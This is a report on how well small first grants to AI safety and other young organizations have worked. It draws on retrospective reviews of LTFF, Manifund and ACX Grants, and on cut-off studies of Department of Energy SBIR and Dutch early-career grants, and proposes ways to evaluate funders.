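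Nearly all of this comes from the groups themselves. Founders find it easier to believe that a funder misunderstood their work than that the funder understood it and wasn't impressed. Funders who give no reasons make this worse, because founders then can't tell which happened. The LTFF could partly settle this by publishing, with the applicants' permission, the scores its managers gave to AI Safety Support and Apart.

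How strongly CAIP's eight rejections count against it depends on whether the funders decided independently. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of rejecting a group that deserves its money. If all eight decide independently, the chance that they all reject such a group is about one in 15,000. If seven simply follow the first, it is 30%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some of the funders had heard about CAIP from third parties and others had doubts about political work in general. The money that came easily in 2024 may be weak evidence for the same reason, since a donor who writes a six-figure check after half an hour is probably also relying on somebody else's opinion.

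The timing also suggests that a shortage of funding contributed to these outcomes, alongside eight or ten separate judgements of quality. Arkose, CAIP and Apart all ran short of money within a few months of one another in 2025. They had started or grown when money was easier to get, and had to renew their funding when at least one of their usual funders was short. In such a year, a group can fall below a funder's standard without getting any worse. This would explain how Arkose could be close to several funders' standards and still get nothing.

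The standard can also fall again. Arkose closed in 2025 because it lacked $200,000, about 0.02% of what Coefficient Giving is on track to commit in 2026. Arkose might still have failed to get the money a year later, but it would have been asking at a much better time.

These groups needed far more than small-grant funds usually give. The LTFF's average grant of $43,000 would have funded Arkose for less than two months, Apart for about two weeks and CAIP for about ten days. They ran into trouble when they needed larger funders to take over, and new groups eventually reach the same point if their first grant succeeds. An excellent team can do good work for six months on a regrantor's money and still close because the next funder took too long to answer.

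## What share of the early bets worked

Nobody has published a tally of what became of the alignment groups that started on a small first grant. The closest thing is one outsider's check of 23 grants that the LTFF made in 2018 and 2019. Between half and three quarters of those did at least as well as expected. Most of the 23 went to individuals, though, so they are weak evidence about organizations.

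### Twenty-three grants, two years later

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the people funded in the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He briefly searched for each one on Google and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people in the field often post their work. He mostly didn't ask anyone for help, because that would have taken much more effort and because he wanted to know how much an outsider could learn alone. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

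He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He sorted the other 23, worth $803,650, into five groups.

| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
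| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

When a reader asked whose expectations these were, Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the LTFF's stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

By this standard, a grant can succeed without anyone knowing whether it made AI safer. The LTFF gave Rob Miles $39,000 for his YouTube videos, which had been getting about 20,000 views each. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the videos' real value depended on whether they produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which was still uncertain.

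A success rate above one half is compatible with EA Funds' view that most small grants return little or nothing, because EA Funds is referring to how much good the grants do, while Sempere mostly checked whether grantees did what they had said they would.

The main difficulty in estimating the success rate is that Sempere could find little about six of the grantees. He was at first inclined to count them as failures, but after following up on some grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The estimate depends on what one assumes about these six and about the five grants he didn't rate.

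| Assumption | Successful grants | Successful share of money |
|---|---|---|
| All six unknown grants failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| The six unknown grants don't count | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All six unknown grants succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |
| The six unknown and five unrated grants all failed | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33% |
| The six unknown and five unrated grants all succeeded | 22 of 28 (79%) | 81% |

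Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than his table implies for the 23 grants he rated. He doesn't explain the figure, but he may have counted only the 11 known successes as a share of all 28 grants, which gives 39% by number and 33% by money. This is a guess.

More than a third of the money went to grantees he knew little about, probably because of one large grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. CFAR can't be in any of the four groups with a verdict. Three of them total less than $150,000, and the fourth would have only $28,500 left for its other five grants, one of which was $39,000 to Miles. CFAR must therefore be among the six grantees he knew little about or the five he didn't rate. If it was one of the five, the other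 four averaged only $11,250, which is very low for these rounds, so it was probably one of the six.

Sempere therefore seems to have reached no verdict on the round's big grant to an organization. CFAR wasn't new, and neither was Ought, which also received money in these rounds. Most other recipients were individuals. Alex Turner, for example, got $30,000 to work towards a thesis on AI systems that accept correction, and Tegan McCaslin got the same amount for independent research on AI forecasting. Sempere said that individuals had done better than organizations, but that there were few organizations to compare them with.

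Among the grants Sempere described publicly, the closest to a bet on a young organization is $50,000 to Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow. Kocherga was already running before the grant, though, and it isn't an alignment group. Its organizer reported that the grant kept it running until 2020, when it became financially independent, and that it later moved its events online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though he found it hard to judge without speaking Russian.

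### Can a fund succeed too often?

Sempere found his figure of 30 to 40% intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk. One reader instead thought the results were so good that the fund probably wasn't taking enough risk. Under hits-based giving, a fund with few failures may be turning away the strange proposals that could become huge successes.

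Sempere replied that failures are good news only in special circumstances. He imagined a bag of sure things, duds and golden tickets. A fund that draws more failures than expected is probably drawing from the duds and golden tickets, which is good news only if that mix is worth much more on average than the sure things.

If a sure thing is worth $100,000 and one long shot in 20 is worth $5 million, the average long shot is worth $250,000, so a fund should prefer long shots even though 95% of them fail. If only one in 100 succeeds, the average long shot is worth $50,000, and a fund that backs long shots achieves half of what it could have with sure things.

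He also doubted that real projects divide so neatly. A policy research group like GovAI can have successes of many sizes, so he would expect a promising one to have some modest successes before large ones. If such a group failed repeatedly, he would become less hopeful about it.

The first reader still worried that a fund might systematically miss exceptional projects by choosing applications that looked typical or safe. If a few outliers produce most of the value, such a fund could in theory do worse than a lottery among applicants. The reader didn't think this was true of the LTFF, and conceded that the share of grants that beat expectations doesn't really test for it.

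That concession seems right, because "more successful than expected" covers everything from a slightly better thesis to an organization that changes the field. Another reader asked for an extra category for extreme successes. Without one, the table would look the same even if one of the 23 grants were worth more than all the others combined.

Sempere compared the results with the purposes of the grants rather than with forecasts. A fund that describes every project hopefully will get more bad surprises by this measure than one that describes the same projects cautiously. So the equal number of good and bad surprises, six of each, doesn't show that the fund's expectations were well calibrated, although a third reader took it as a sign that they were.

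### What 23 grants will usually miss

A sample this small also can't measure how often very large successes occur. If 2% of a fund's grants turn out like Timaeus, the chance that a set of 23 grants contains none of them is about 63% (0.98^23).

If 2% of small first grants succeed, a sample of 23 grants has a 63% chance of containing no successes, a 29% chance of containing exactly one, and an 8% chance of containing more. The success rate in the sample would therefore be either zero or at least 4%, and never the true 2%. A sample needs 149 grants to have a 95% chance of containing at least one success.

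Sempere rated 23 of the more than 820 grants the LTFF made, or fewer than 3%. If 2% of all the grants were huge successes, there would be about 16 of them. The 23 aren't a random sample, since they come from two early rounds, and readers pointed out in 2021 that the fund had already changed a good deal.

The ordinary success rate is easier to measure but still uncertain. Of the 17 grants with a verdict, 11 succeeded. Even if those 17 were a random sample of similar grants, that result would be consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 83%.

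The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) haven't given a count either. EA Funds calls the fund highly impactful and notes that many organizations got their first check from it, but doesn't say how many did or how many of those still exist. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh refers to the fund's track record but doesn't give a success rate.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't appear to have followed up on a whole round of grants either. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, sorts its grants by the kind of work they paid for and reports that many earlier grantees have recently moved mainly into AI. It doesn't cover what the grantees did with the money.

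### Manifund's chosen examples

Manifund has reviewed its regrants twice, and both times the reviewer chose which ones to discuss. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) covers three he admired and three he thought suited the programme less well.

The three grants Richardson admired went to Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Gavin Leech, who wrote an overview of AI safety research. Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors and more from other donors. The overview came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition. A planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. Richardson would still have endorsed it if he had known the result in advance.

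The regrants that fit poorly were much larger. Epoch AI got $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, and Richardson couldn't tell from the little public information whether the benchmark might speed up AI capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's director, a Manifund regrantor, gave the center $250,000 for a publication. SaferAI, which studies how companies manage AI risk, got $100,000, and Richardson worried that it was growing too fast for its leaders' experience.

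None of the three poor fits had failed. Austin Chen wrote in a note that some of the recipients deserved far more money, and that the regrants weren't good examples of what regranting can do better than other funding. So three good fits and three poor ones don't amount to a 50% success rate. The poor fits received about three quarters of the money in the six regrants, but that share doesn't measure success either, because Richardson chose the six.

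Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, objected to his place on the list. His publication had been running for only two weeks, and he thought his earlier regrant for the benchmark on hazardous knowledge would be a better example. A year later, Manifund included that benchmark among its greatest hits. Readers could judge his record as a regrantor quite differently depending on which of the two grants they see.

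For the 2026 list, a Manifund staff member asked Anthropic's Claude to go through the regrants and rank the best ones in retrospect. Manifund thought Claude did a pretty good job and published the entries ranked first to fifth and eighth. Manifund linked to the ranking but didn't explain why it left out the sixth and seventh.

Using an AI model to rank the grants might make a full review much cheaper. But a ranking doesn't show how many grants succeeded, because one will come first even if all of them failed. A model that relies on public information will also tend to favor groups that are easy to read about.

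The six published entries cover seven projects, since Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom share one. Manifund has therefore named about 3.5% of the 201 projects in its public data as successes. Those seven received roughly $741,000, or 14% of the programme's money. These percentages are minimums, and would be success rates only if someone had checked the other 194 projects and found no more successes. One of the seven, Apollo Research, doesn't qualify as a small-grant success.

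The public data cover all 331 grants but don't record what happened afterwards. Of these, 185 came before the 2025 cycle, so most are probably old enough to follow up. It is too soon to judge the few 2025 grants that look like early money for new organizations, such as $12,000 in seed funding for AI Governance Exchange and $5,000 for Evitable, a new nonprofit.

### A funder that followed everyone

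Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has come closer than any of these funders to publishing a full follow-up on his grants. His programme, ACX Grants, supports projects in many fields, and AI safety is only a small part of it. By mid-2025 it had made 73 grants in two rounds for about $3 million, or roughly $41,000 each, which is close to the LTFF's average.

A year after the first round, Alexander asked the grantees to rate their own progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". The average was 6.5, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*. Of the 33 ratings he published, 24 were above 5 and five were below it. He thought the grantees might have been too modest when they applied, they might be exaggerating now, or things might have gone better than expected. Money from the FTX Future Fund had helped several grantees.

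Sempere thought only six of the 17 LTFF grants he could judge had beaten expectations. The comparison is rough because the projects are different, but it suggests that a funder who relies on grantees' own ratings will overestimate how well its grants did.

The ratings were also poor predictions. Confirm Solutions, which was developing software to check the design of drug trials, gave itself 10 and later dropped the project to work on AI safety. Growth Teams, which advises developing countries on economic growth, gave itself 6 and later won support from several large foundations. The journal Seeds of Science also gave itself 6 and closed in 2025.

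Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* revisits the grants in 2025, including the failures. One researcher found his project harder than expected and returned the money. An open-source vaccine group seemed to have mostly fizzled out. Thirteen of the 40 grantees in the first round sent no update, but many people told Scott Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder, so silence was only weak evidence of failure. He could often learn what had happened from a website or a LinkedIn page.

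Two of the 40 grants were meant to help individuals start or continue careers in AI safety research, and both seem to have worked. One recipient became a professor and now leads AI safety research at a university. The other runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.

#### Ten young organizations

The two sets of updates make it possible to follow ten first-round grantees who, by the 2022 update, were running or setting up what looks like a young organization. Choosing them from that update, which predates the later results, avoids picking only the survivors. The last column applies this report's categories to what the grantees and Alexander said in June 2025.

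| Organization | Late 2022 | June 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Impact for Chickens | Two employees, $800,000 raised | Four lawsuits filed | Established |
| Manifold | $2.4 million raised | A large prediction market with several spin-offs | Established |
| Valuebase | Just incorporated, under another name | A company with well-known investors | Established |
| Growth Teams | Another $130,000 raised | Three large foundations among its funders | Established |
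| Good Ancestors | Just founded, under another name | Lobbying the Australian government | At least continuing small |
| Good Science Project | Launched that April | Still proposing reforms to American science funding | At least continuing small |
| Highway Pharmaceuticals | $300,000 raised | Two drugs in clinical development | At least continuing small |
| Ivy Natal | Trying to produce egg cells in the laboratory | Still running experiments | At least continuing small |
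| Confirm Solutions | Two or three full-time staff | Changed field, and two members went to work at Anthropic | Unclear, perhaps absorbed |
| Seeds of Science | Journal running with a part-time assistant | Closed | Closed |

Eight of the ten were still active. Four were established, and another four may have been, but the updates include too little about their staff and funders to tell.

The result depends somewhat on which groups the table includes. The table leaves out the vaccine group, which appears to be older than the grant, and Climate 24x7, a policy project that may never have been a separate organization. If both belong in the table and have stalled, the share of established groups falls from 40–80% to 33–67%. The table also omits a new biosecurity center at Stanford because it is part of a university and asked Alexander to keep its details private.

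Two other grantees founded companies after the 2022 update. The table omits them because including them would require including every grantee who might have founded something and didn't. It is unclear whether ACX Grants was the first funder of all ten.

These organizations had advantages that an unknown alignment group might lack. Several grantees told Alexander that exposure on his popular blog had been as important to them as the money. He can also be selective, and funded 42 of 654 applications in his third round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

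#### Was it worth $3 million?

Alexander also tried to estimate what the two rounds had been worth. On Astral Codex Ten, he put the combined value of the resulting start-ups at about $50 million. An investor at that stage usually gets around 5%, which would be worth $2.5 million. Start-ups made up about a fifth of the grants, so if the charities did equally well, their share would be worth another $10 million.

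He called this a sanity check and not a real number, and noted that much of the start-ups' value came from one company. The larger problem is that the charities account for four fifths of the total, and the estimate assumes that they did as well as the start-ups, although a donor to a charity would most like to know whether they did.

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with obvious credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than the rest. Both had looked at failures as well as successes, so their findings are better evidence that experience helps than any list of thriving groups. But neither published the numbers behind these findings, and Alexander pointed out that Manifold, one of his greatest successes, had been the kind of scrappy start-up that usually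 floundered.

The ten organizations provide very little evidence about alignment groups. Good Ancestors began by lobbying on biosecurity and existential risk, and now works on AI safety policy. Confirm Solutions turned to AI safety only after giving up on drug trials. The other eight work on things like chickens, land taxes and prediction markets, where a young organization can win a lawsuit or attract paying customers within three years. A group with a new theory of how neural networks learn may have nothing comparable to show by then, even if the theory is right.

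## Whether the first grant made the difference

Even a complete count of successful groups would not show how many would have succeeded without their first grants. Suppose 60 of one funder's 100 groups become established, but 50 of them would have done so anyway. The funder made the difference for 10 groups. If a second funder has 30 established groups, and 10 of them would have become established without its grants, it made the difference for 20, twice as many as the first.

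The grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe it for a single group, because the group either got the money or didn't.

### Four possible effects

A first grant may be the only reason a group exists. It may let the group start sooner or bring it to other funders' attention. Or it may change nothing for the group, because somebody else would have paid.

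| Effect | Without the grant | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The group exists | The founders give up or take other jobs | Similar founders whom the funder rejected mostly gave up |
| It starts sooner | The same work begins later | Dated records of when the next money arrived |
| Other funders take notice | The group starts but raises less afterwards | Funders' notes from the time on how they heard of the group and why they gave |
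| Nothing changes | Someone else pays at about the same time | Another funder had already decided to pay |

Checking later what rejected applicants did is more informative than asking applicants what they will do if the funder says no. Their answers don't help much, because someone who wants a grant has an obvious reason to say the project will end without it.

If another funder would have paid for the organization, that funder can spend its money on its next choice instead. The grant's real effect is then whatever that next project achieves, which could be a lot or very little.

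Small funders worry about paying for projects that a larger funder would have covered, and this worry can delay projects. A reader of Manifund's (2026) post on the timing of donations recalled that some SFF grantmakers were less likely to back a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. The reader suggested that a large funder should repay any small funder that had backed a project first, much as SFF repays its speculation grantors. The small funder could then give a group a head start at almost no cost.

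### What the founders and funders say

Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, told Manifund that his first grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. He was also "pretty sure it played a significant role" in later fundraising from SFF and others, because anyone could see who was backing the work and why.

The dates support his first claim. SFF's much larger grant came a few months after the regrants, so the team could probably have started then. The second claim is harder to check. The team had already applied to SFF when it asked Manifund for money, so SFF already knew about the team, though the regrant may have made SFF more confident in it.

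Richardson thinks the later money would probably have come anyway, but wasn't guaranteed. He and Hoogland could both be right. If the regrant raised the chance of getting SFF's $455,000 from 70% to 90%, Timaeus would probably have received the money without it, but the regrant still increased Timaeus's expected funding by $91,000.

The value of the regrant's head start depends on whether it lasts. If everything Timaeus did afterwards happened three months sooner, Resolution also exists three months sooner. But if Coefficient Giving would have funded Resolution in the summer of 2026 anyway, the regrant only gave Timaeus a few more months of research before then.

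The regrantors also seem to have been unusually likely to fund Timaeus. Austin Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, because everyone thought both were obviously good. If one regrantor had declined to fund Timaeus, another might well have done so. The programme as a whole therefore deserves more of the credit than any of the four people who funded Timaeus.

Hoogland's testimony is weak evidence, though there is no reason to doubt his honesty. He knows when his team could afford to start, but he didn't witness SFF's decision. Founders also have reason to be generous to people who funded them early and might fund them again. And Manifund quoted him in a post meant to attract donors to regranting, where a founder who thought a similar grant had made no difference would be unlikely to appear.

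There is better evidence that nobody else was about to fund ChinaTalk. Joel Becker, one of its two regrantors, said at the time that philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise. Advertisers could be nervous too, and Jordan Schneider was hoping to live on subscriptions. But ChinaTalk already existed, so the grant most likely let him spend more time on it sooner.

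The clearest case of other funders taking notice is Gavin Leech's update to his overview of AI safety research. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000, and two regrantors quickly funded the smaller version of the project. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then read about it in a forum post by Manifund, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Putz might have learned of the project anyway.

There is no good evidence that any of the groups that grew exists only because of its first grant. Becker doubted that Rob Long needed his $7,200, and Timaeus had other applications pending. Little is known about what Johnny Lin would have done without his $2,500 for Neuronpedia. First grants may still often make the difference, because once funded, a founder who would have given up without the money looks the same as one who would have carried on.

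### Seed grants and top-ups

Manifund tries to increase its counterfactual effect by preferring seed grants, which it compares to angel investments in people whom other funders undervalue. Chen contrasts these with "post-Series A top-ups", or extra money for organizations that large funders already support. He thinks other funders learn little from a top-up, since they already know the organization is good.

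The three grants that Richardson considered poor fits for regranting were all top-ups in this sense. In one, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a benchmark. Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, though Aschenbrenner pointed out that none of it was for this project. Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch and its other funders valued the benchmark less than the rest of Epoch's work. And if Epoch would otherwise have moved some of its general funds to the benchmark, the regrant in effect paid for whatever Epoch would have cut to do so.

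Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication there, now called AI Frontiers. Richardson thought that donors who admired the center could give to it directly. Regranting is more useful to donors who trust Hendrycks to find good projects elsewhere. Hendrycks fairly objected that the publication was too new to judge, but that doesn't show that the center needed regranting money. Richardson conceded that he might care less about how AI Frontiers was funded if it had a big impact.

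In defending his $100,000 regrant to SaferAI, Adam Gleave said it was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which made it less likely that someone else would have provided the money. But SaferAI mentioned several institutional and private funders in its own proposal. Richardson also thought that more money might do little for a group whose leaders were short of experience as well as funds.

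An organization's age only roughly predicts how much difference a grant will make. Apart Research had been running for years when it came within weeks of disbanding in 2025, and a top-up then could have saved it. A seed grant to a founder with three other offers makes much less difference. Chen himself notes that an established organization can sometimes use an extra dollar better than a new one.

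### Energy firms on either side of a cut-off

In other fields, economists have measured the effects of early grants by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If the two groups were alike beforehand, any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, did this for small companies that applied for grants from the US Department of Energy. The department's Small Business Innovation Research programme runs narrow competitions on subjects such as solar-powered desalination. Winners get a first grant of up to $150,000, about the usual ceiling for a first grant in alignment, for about nine months of early testing. They can later apply for a second grant of up to $1 million.

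*The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) covers 428 grant competitions between 1995 and 2013, with an average of 10.6 applicants and 1.7 awards each. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many to fund. The officials don't know where the cut-off will fall, so they can't adjust the rankings to get a favourite funded. Firms just above and just below the cut-off looked similar. For example, about 9% of the winners and 8% of the losers had already raised venture capital.

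Howell (2014) first reported in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* that the first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. That draft found no robust effect on survival, but in the online appendix to the published paper, winners were 11 to 15 percentage points more likely to stay in business. Howell (2019) later found in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* that the first grant gave firms about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without it.

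A list of successes can also be misleading. By these figures, about ten of every 19 winners that raised venture capital would have raised it without the grant. If the department had claimed credit for all 19, it would have overstated its effect by roughly a factor of two.

Howell also tested whether investors treated the grant as a stamp of approval. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would later succeed, so investors had no good reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. The size of the grant also seems to have mattered, which it shouldn't if the award is only a stamp of approval. Howell estimates that the grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 9 percentage points in 2008 and 2009, when it was $100,000, and by 18 points in the next two years, when it was $150,000. Other things changed over those years, so this comparison is weaker evidence than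 the one around the cut-off.

Howell concludes that firms used the money to show that their technology worked. One of them, Oscilla Power, won a grant in May 2011 to test equipment for generating electricity from ocean waves, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said that the testing had helped but that the award itself had no value as a certification. Nearly all of the 30 venture capitalists Howell interviewed agreed.

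The $1 million second grant did much less, with no measurable effect on venture capital or growth and only a small one on patents, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research. In 2012 the department spent $112 million on 111 of these larger grants, and Brown and Howell calculate that the same money would have paid for about 750 more first grants. This is weaker evidence for seed grants over top-ups than it appears, because the second stage is a worse test than the first. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and many of those had already found investors. The programme also excluded firms controlled by outside investors. The second grant may therefore have gone to firms with weaker prospects.

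### Dutch scientists on either side of a cut-off

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used the same method to study young scientists in the Netherlands. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to lead to more success, even among equally able people. The national science funder scores recent PhDs' applications for a €250,000 early-career grant and pays everyone above a fixed threshold.

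| Outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won Dutch grants raised about €180,000 more than those who narrowly missed out, not counting the first grant. But winning didn't increase their publications or citations.

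Roughly a third of the gap comes from losers who stopped applying. A quarter of the narrow losers who applied for the mid-career grant won it, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. If the winning group's applicants had succeeded only as often as the losing group's, about 15% of all narrow winners would have won the grant instead of 26%. The rest of the gap could reflect reviewers who are impressed by earlier awards, or better proposals from people who had more time to prepare them.

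Other research points in the same direction, though the effect may usually be smaller. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers six funders in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who narrowly won early funding, 20% won later funding, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed it, a gap that could be due to chance. The data also couldn't show whether unsuccessful applicants had found money from a different funder. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners later raised more research income but did not produce more or better-cited work overall, although women who won did gain citations and influence.

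### What carries over to alignment groups

The energy study makes it plausible that $150,000 or less can change what happens to a young organization. The effect on venture capital was larger in lean years and for the youngest firms, which suggests that first grants matter most when money is scarce. A first grant in 2023 may therefore have changed more than the same grant would in 2026.

The Dutch study is a reason to avoid treating later funding as proof of better research, as Manifund does when it values Timaeus by the Resolution grant. It also suggests that a rejection can end a promising project by discouraging its founder. Bol and colleagues propose telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. This would take small-grant funds little extra work, since at least one of them, the LTFF, already had the scores.

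An endorsement may count for more in alignment than it did in energy. Venture capitalists had no reason to trust the officials' rankings, but an alignment funder may have good reason to trust Evan Hubinger's opinion of someone he has mentored. Hoogland could therefore be right about his public grant even though Oscilla's chief executive was right about his own. But if a large funder's budget is fixed, praise for one group only moves money away from another.

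Neither study provides much evidence about very large successes, on which the case for hits-based giving mostly depends. A comparison around a cut-off measures the effect on applicants who barely won, and a group like Timaeus, which had four regrantors behind it, was probably well above the cut-off. The effect on the best applicants could be larger, because they can achieve more, or smaller, because they are the most likely to find money elsewhere.

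The outcomes are also harder to measure. Alignment groups rarely have investors or customers, so a study would have to judge the research itself.

### The grants the LTFF put on hold

The LTFF may have accidentally created the conditions for a similar study in 2023, when it put roughly the weakest 40% of its planned grants on hold. The managers thought these applications were good enough to fund but held them because of the fund's finances, which makes them a much better comparison group than ordinary rejections.

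An evaluator could use the managers' original scores to match each held application with one that scored about the same but was funded, probably in the year or so before the hold. The evaluator would then find out whether and when each project went ahead, who paid for it, whether it produced what the applicant had proposed, and whether any organization exists today. If most of the held projects went ahead at about the same time with other funding, the grants had changed little. If most went ahead six months late, the grants had mainly helped projects start sooner.

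A second comparison would be between the held applications and those that scored just high enough to be funded in the same months. Both groups would have faced the same shortage of money, but the funded applications would have been slightly better to begin with. Using applications from 2022 avoids that problem, but money was much easier to find for most of that year, so a 2022 grantee might have done better simply because other funders were generous. If the two comparisons gave similar results, neither problem would be likely to explain them.

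Several other things could bias it:

- The managers may have made exceptions for urgent or especially exciting projects, which would make the paid group look better than it should.
- The fund expected to pay some of the held grants once it had raised more money. Moving those applicants into the paid group would distort the comparison, since the managers would have picked the ones they liked most. The evaluator should leave everyone in the group they started in, even though this makes any effect look smaller.
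- Grantees sent the fund progress reports, and applicants on hold had no reason to. The evaluator would have to search for both in the same way, ideally without knowing who had been paid.
- A long wait can do more harm than a quick rejection. One person who applied that April heard nothing for about four months despite emailing twice, and another donor may hesitate while the fund is undecided, as happened to AI Safety Support. The difference between the groups would include this harm as well as the effect of the money.

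The biggest limitation is the small number of applications. The LTFF had been making about 20 grants a month, and a three-month hold would have affected around 24. Suppose a grant raised the chance of founding a lasting organization from 10% to 19%, as the energy grants did for the chance of getting venture capital. The evaluator would then expect two or three lasting organizations from 24 held applicants and four or five from 24 paid ones. Chance could easily produce that difference or hide it. By comparison, Howell had almost 1,900 applicants right next to a cut-off.

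Even a study this small could show whether the projects happened at all. If 20 of the 24 paid projects went ahead and only eight of the held ones did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the projects would be one person's research or training, so the results would apply mainly to individuals. But they would be the first direct evidence of what a small alignment fund's grants had changed, and the LTFF's former managers already have the list of names.

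## Why so few evaluations have been made, and whether more are worth their cost

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) said for years that they wanted to check the results of more of their grants. They read progress reports, informally reviewed some past grants and commissioned outside work. But they don't appear to have published a retrospective evaluation before announcing the fund's closure in August 2026.

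### What the managers said

In December 2020 the fund's volunteer managers answered questions from the public in a thread called *Long-Term Future Fund*. One of them said that the managers collected progress reports and evaluated a grantee's earlier work in detail when that grantee applied for more money. They also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. The manager wanted to be more systematic, but thought many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, so the fund would have to evaluate only some of them.

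To make better decisions, the manager would have studied grants that the fund's managers had disagreed about or hoped to repeat. To be accountable to donors, the manager would instead have studied grants that donors disliked or that involved a conflict of interest. Both choices are sensible, but neither would show how often the LTFF's grants succeeded, because unusual grants may do much better or worse than the rest.

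By 2023 some evaluations were under way. The fund was trying to have outside groups do most of them, to reduce bias and make the results easier to share. It planned to look particularly at upskilling grants, which pay people to learn the skills they need for AI safety work. Quick internal checks suggested that these grants were often useful, and the fund hoped to share data within a few months.

In 2024 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied to Nicolae's post about the missing video game, saying that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but had been unhappy with the results, and that better public evaluation should probably be a priority for the next half-year. The manager didn't say who had done the work or what was wrong with it, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators did a poor job or the task was harder than expected. Two years later, Parikh announced the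 fund's closure in a post that doesn't mention any evaluation.

The fund had also begun to publish less about its decisions. Asya Bergal, its chair from 2021 to 2023, stopped requiring detailed reports on new grants because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* (2023), she recalls hoping that individual managers would still write their own, and admits that they were never going to without her encouragement. She saw a choice between helping the wider community learn and making more good grants, and preferred to make more good grants.

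### Small grants and the cost of checking them

Small grants are harder to evaluate economically. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes four of the evaluations, or "lookbacks", that GiveWell began publishing in 2025, including one of a $17 million grant. A funder willing to spend 1% of a grant on evaluating it could spend $170,000 on a grant of that size, enough for a good deal of research. For the LTFF's average grant of $43,000, 1% would be $430, or about four hours of work at $100 an hour.

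A few hours can be enough to read an application, email the grantee and look at what they produced. At five hours per grant and $100 an hour, checking all of the LTFF's roughly 820 grants would cost about $410,000, or 1.2% of the $35 million the fund gave out.

Evaluating a random sample of 80 grants would cost $40,000, slightly less than one average grant. If half of the sampled projects had delivered what they promised, the share for all 820 would probably be between about 39% and 61%. A donor who has no idea whether most projects deliver anything would learn a lot from this.

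Like Sempere's 23 grants, the sample could easily miss rare, very large successes. If the LTFF had funded four of them, a sample of 80 would have a 66% chance of containing none. The managers probably know which grants those were, so an evaluator could examine the grants they consider most successful separately and use the random sample for the rest.

The sample would also contain few organizations. If a fifth of the grants in it went to young organizations, there would be only 16, and the estimate of the share that had closed could be off by about 25 percentage points. Sampling only grants to young organizations would better suit an evaluator interested mainly in organizations.

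The $40,000 spent on the evaluation has to do more good than it would have done as another average grant. The LTFF made about $9.1 million in grants in the year to March 2023, so the evaluation would have been worth its cost if it had made one such year's grants 0.5% more valuable. But it can improve future grants only if somebody changes a decision because of it.

At least some people expected to use the results of evaluations. The person who asked about upskilling grants in 2023 said that the success rate would affect how often they recommended that path, and that they knew grantmakers who would want the data too. An evaluation might also have helped the LTFF's managers, who weren't sure whether to favour grants that most of them liked or fund anything that one of them loved. They had scored every application, so they could have compared how the two kinds of grant turned out.

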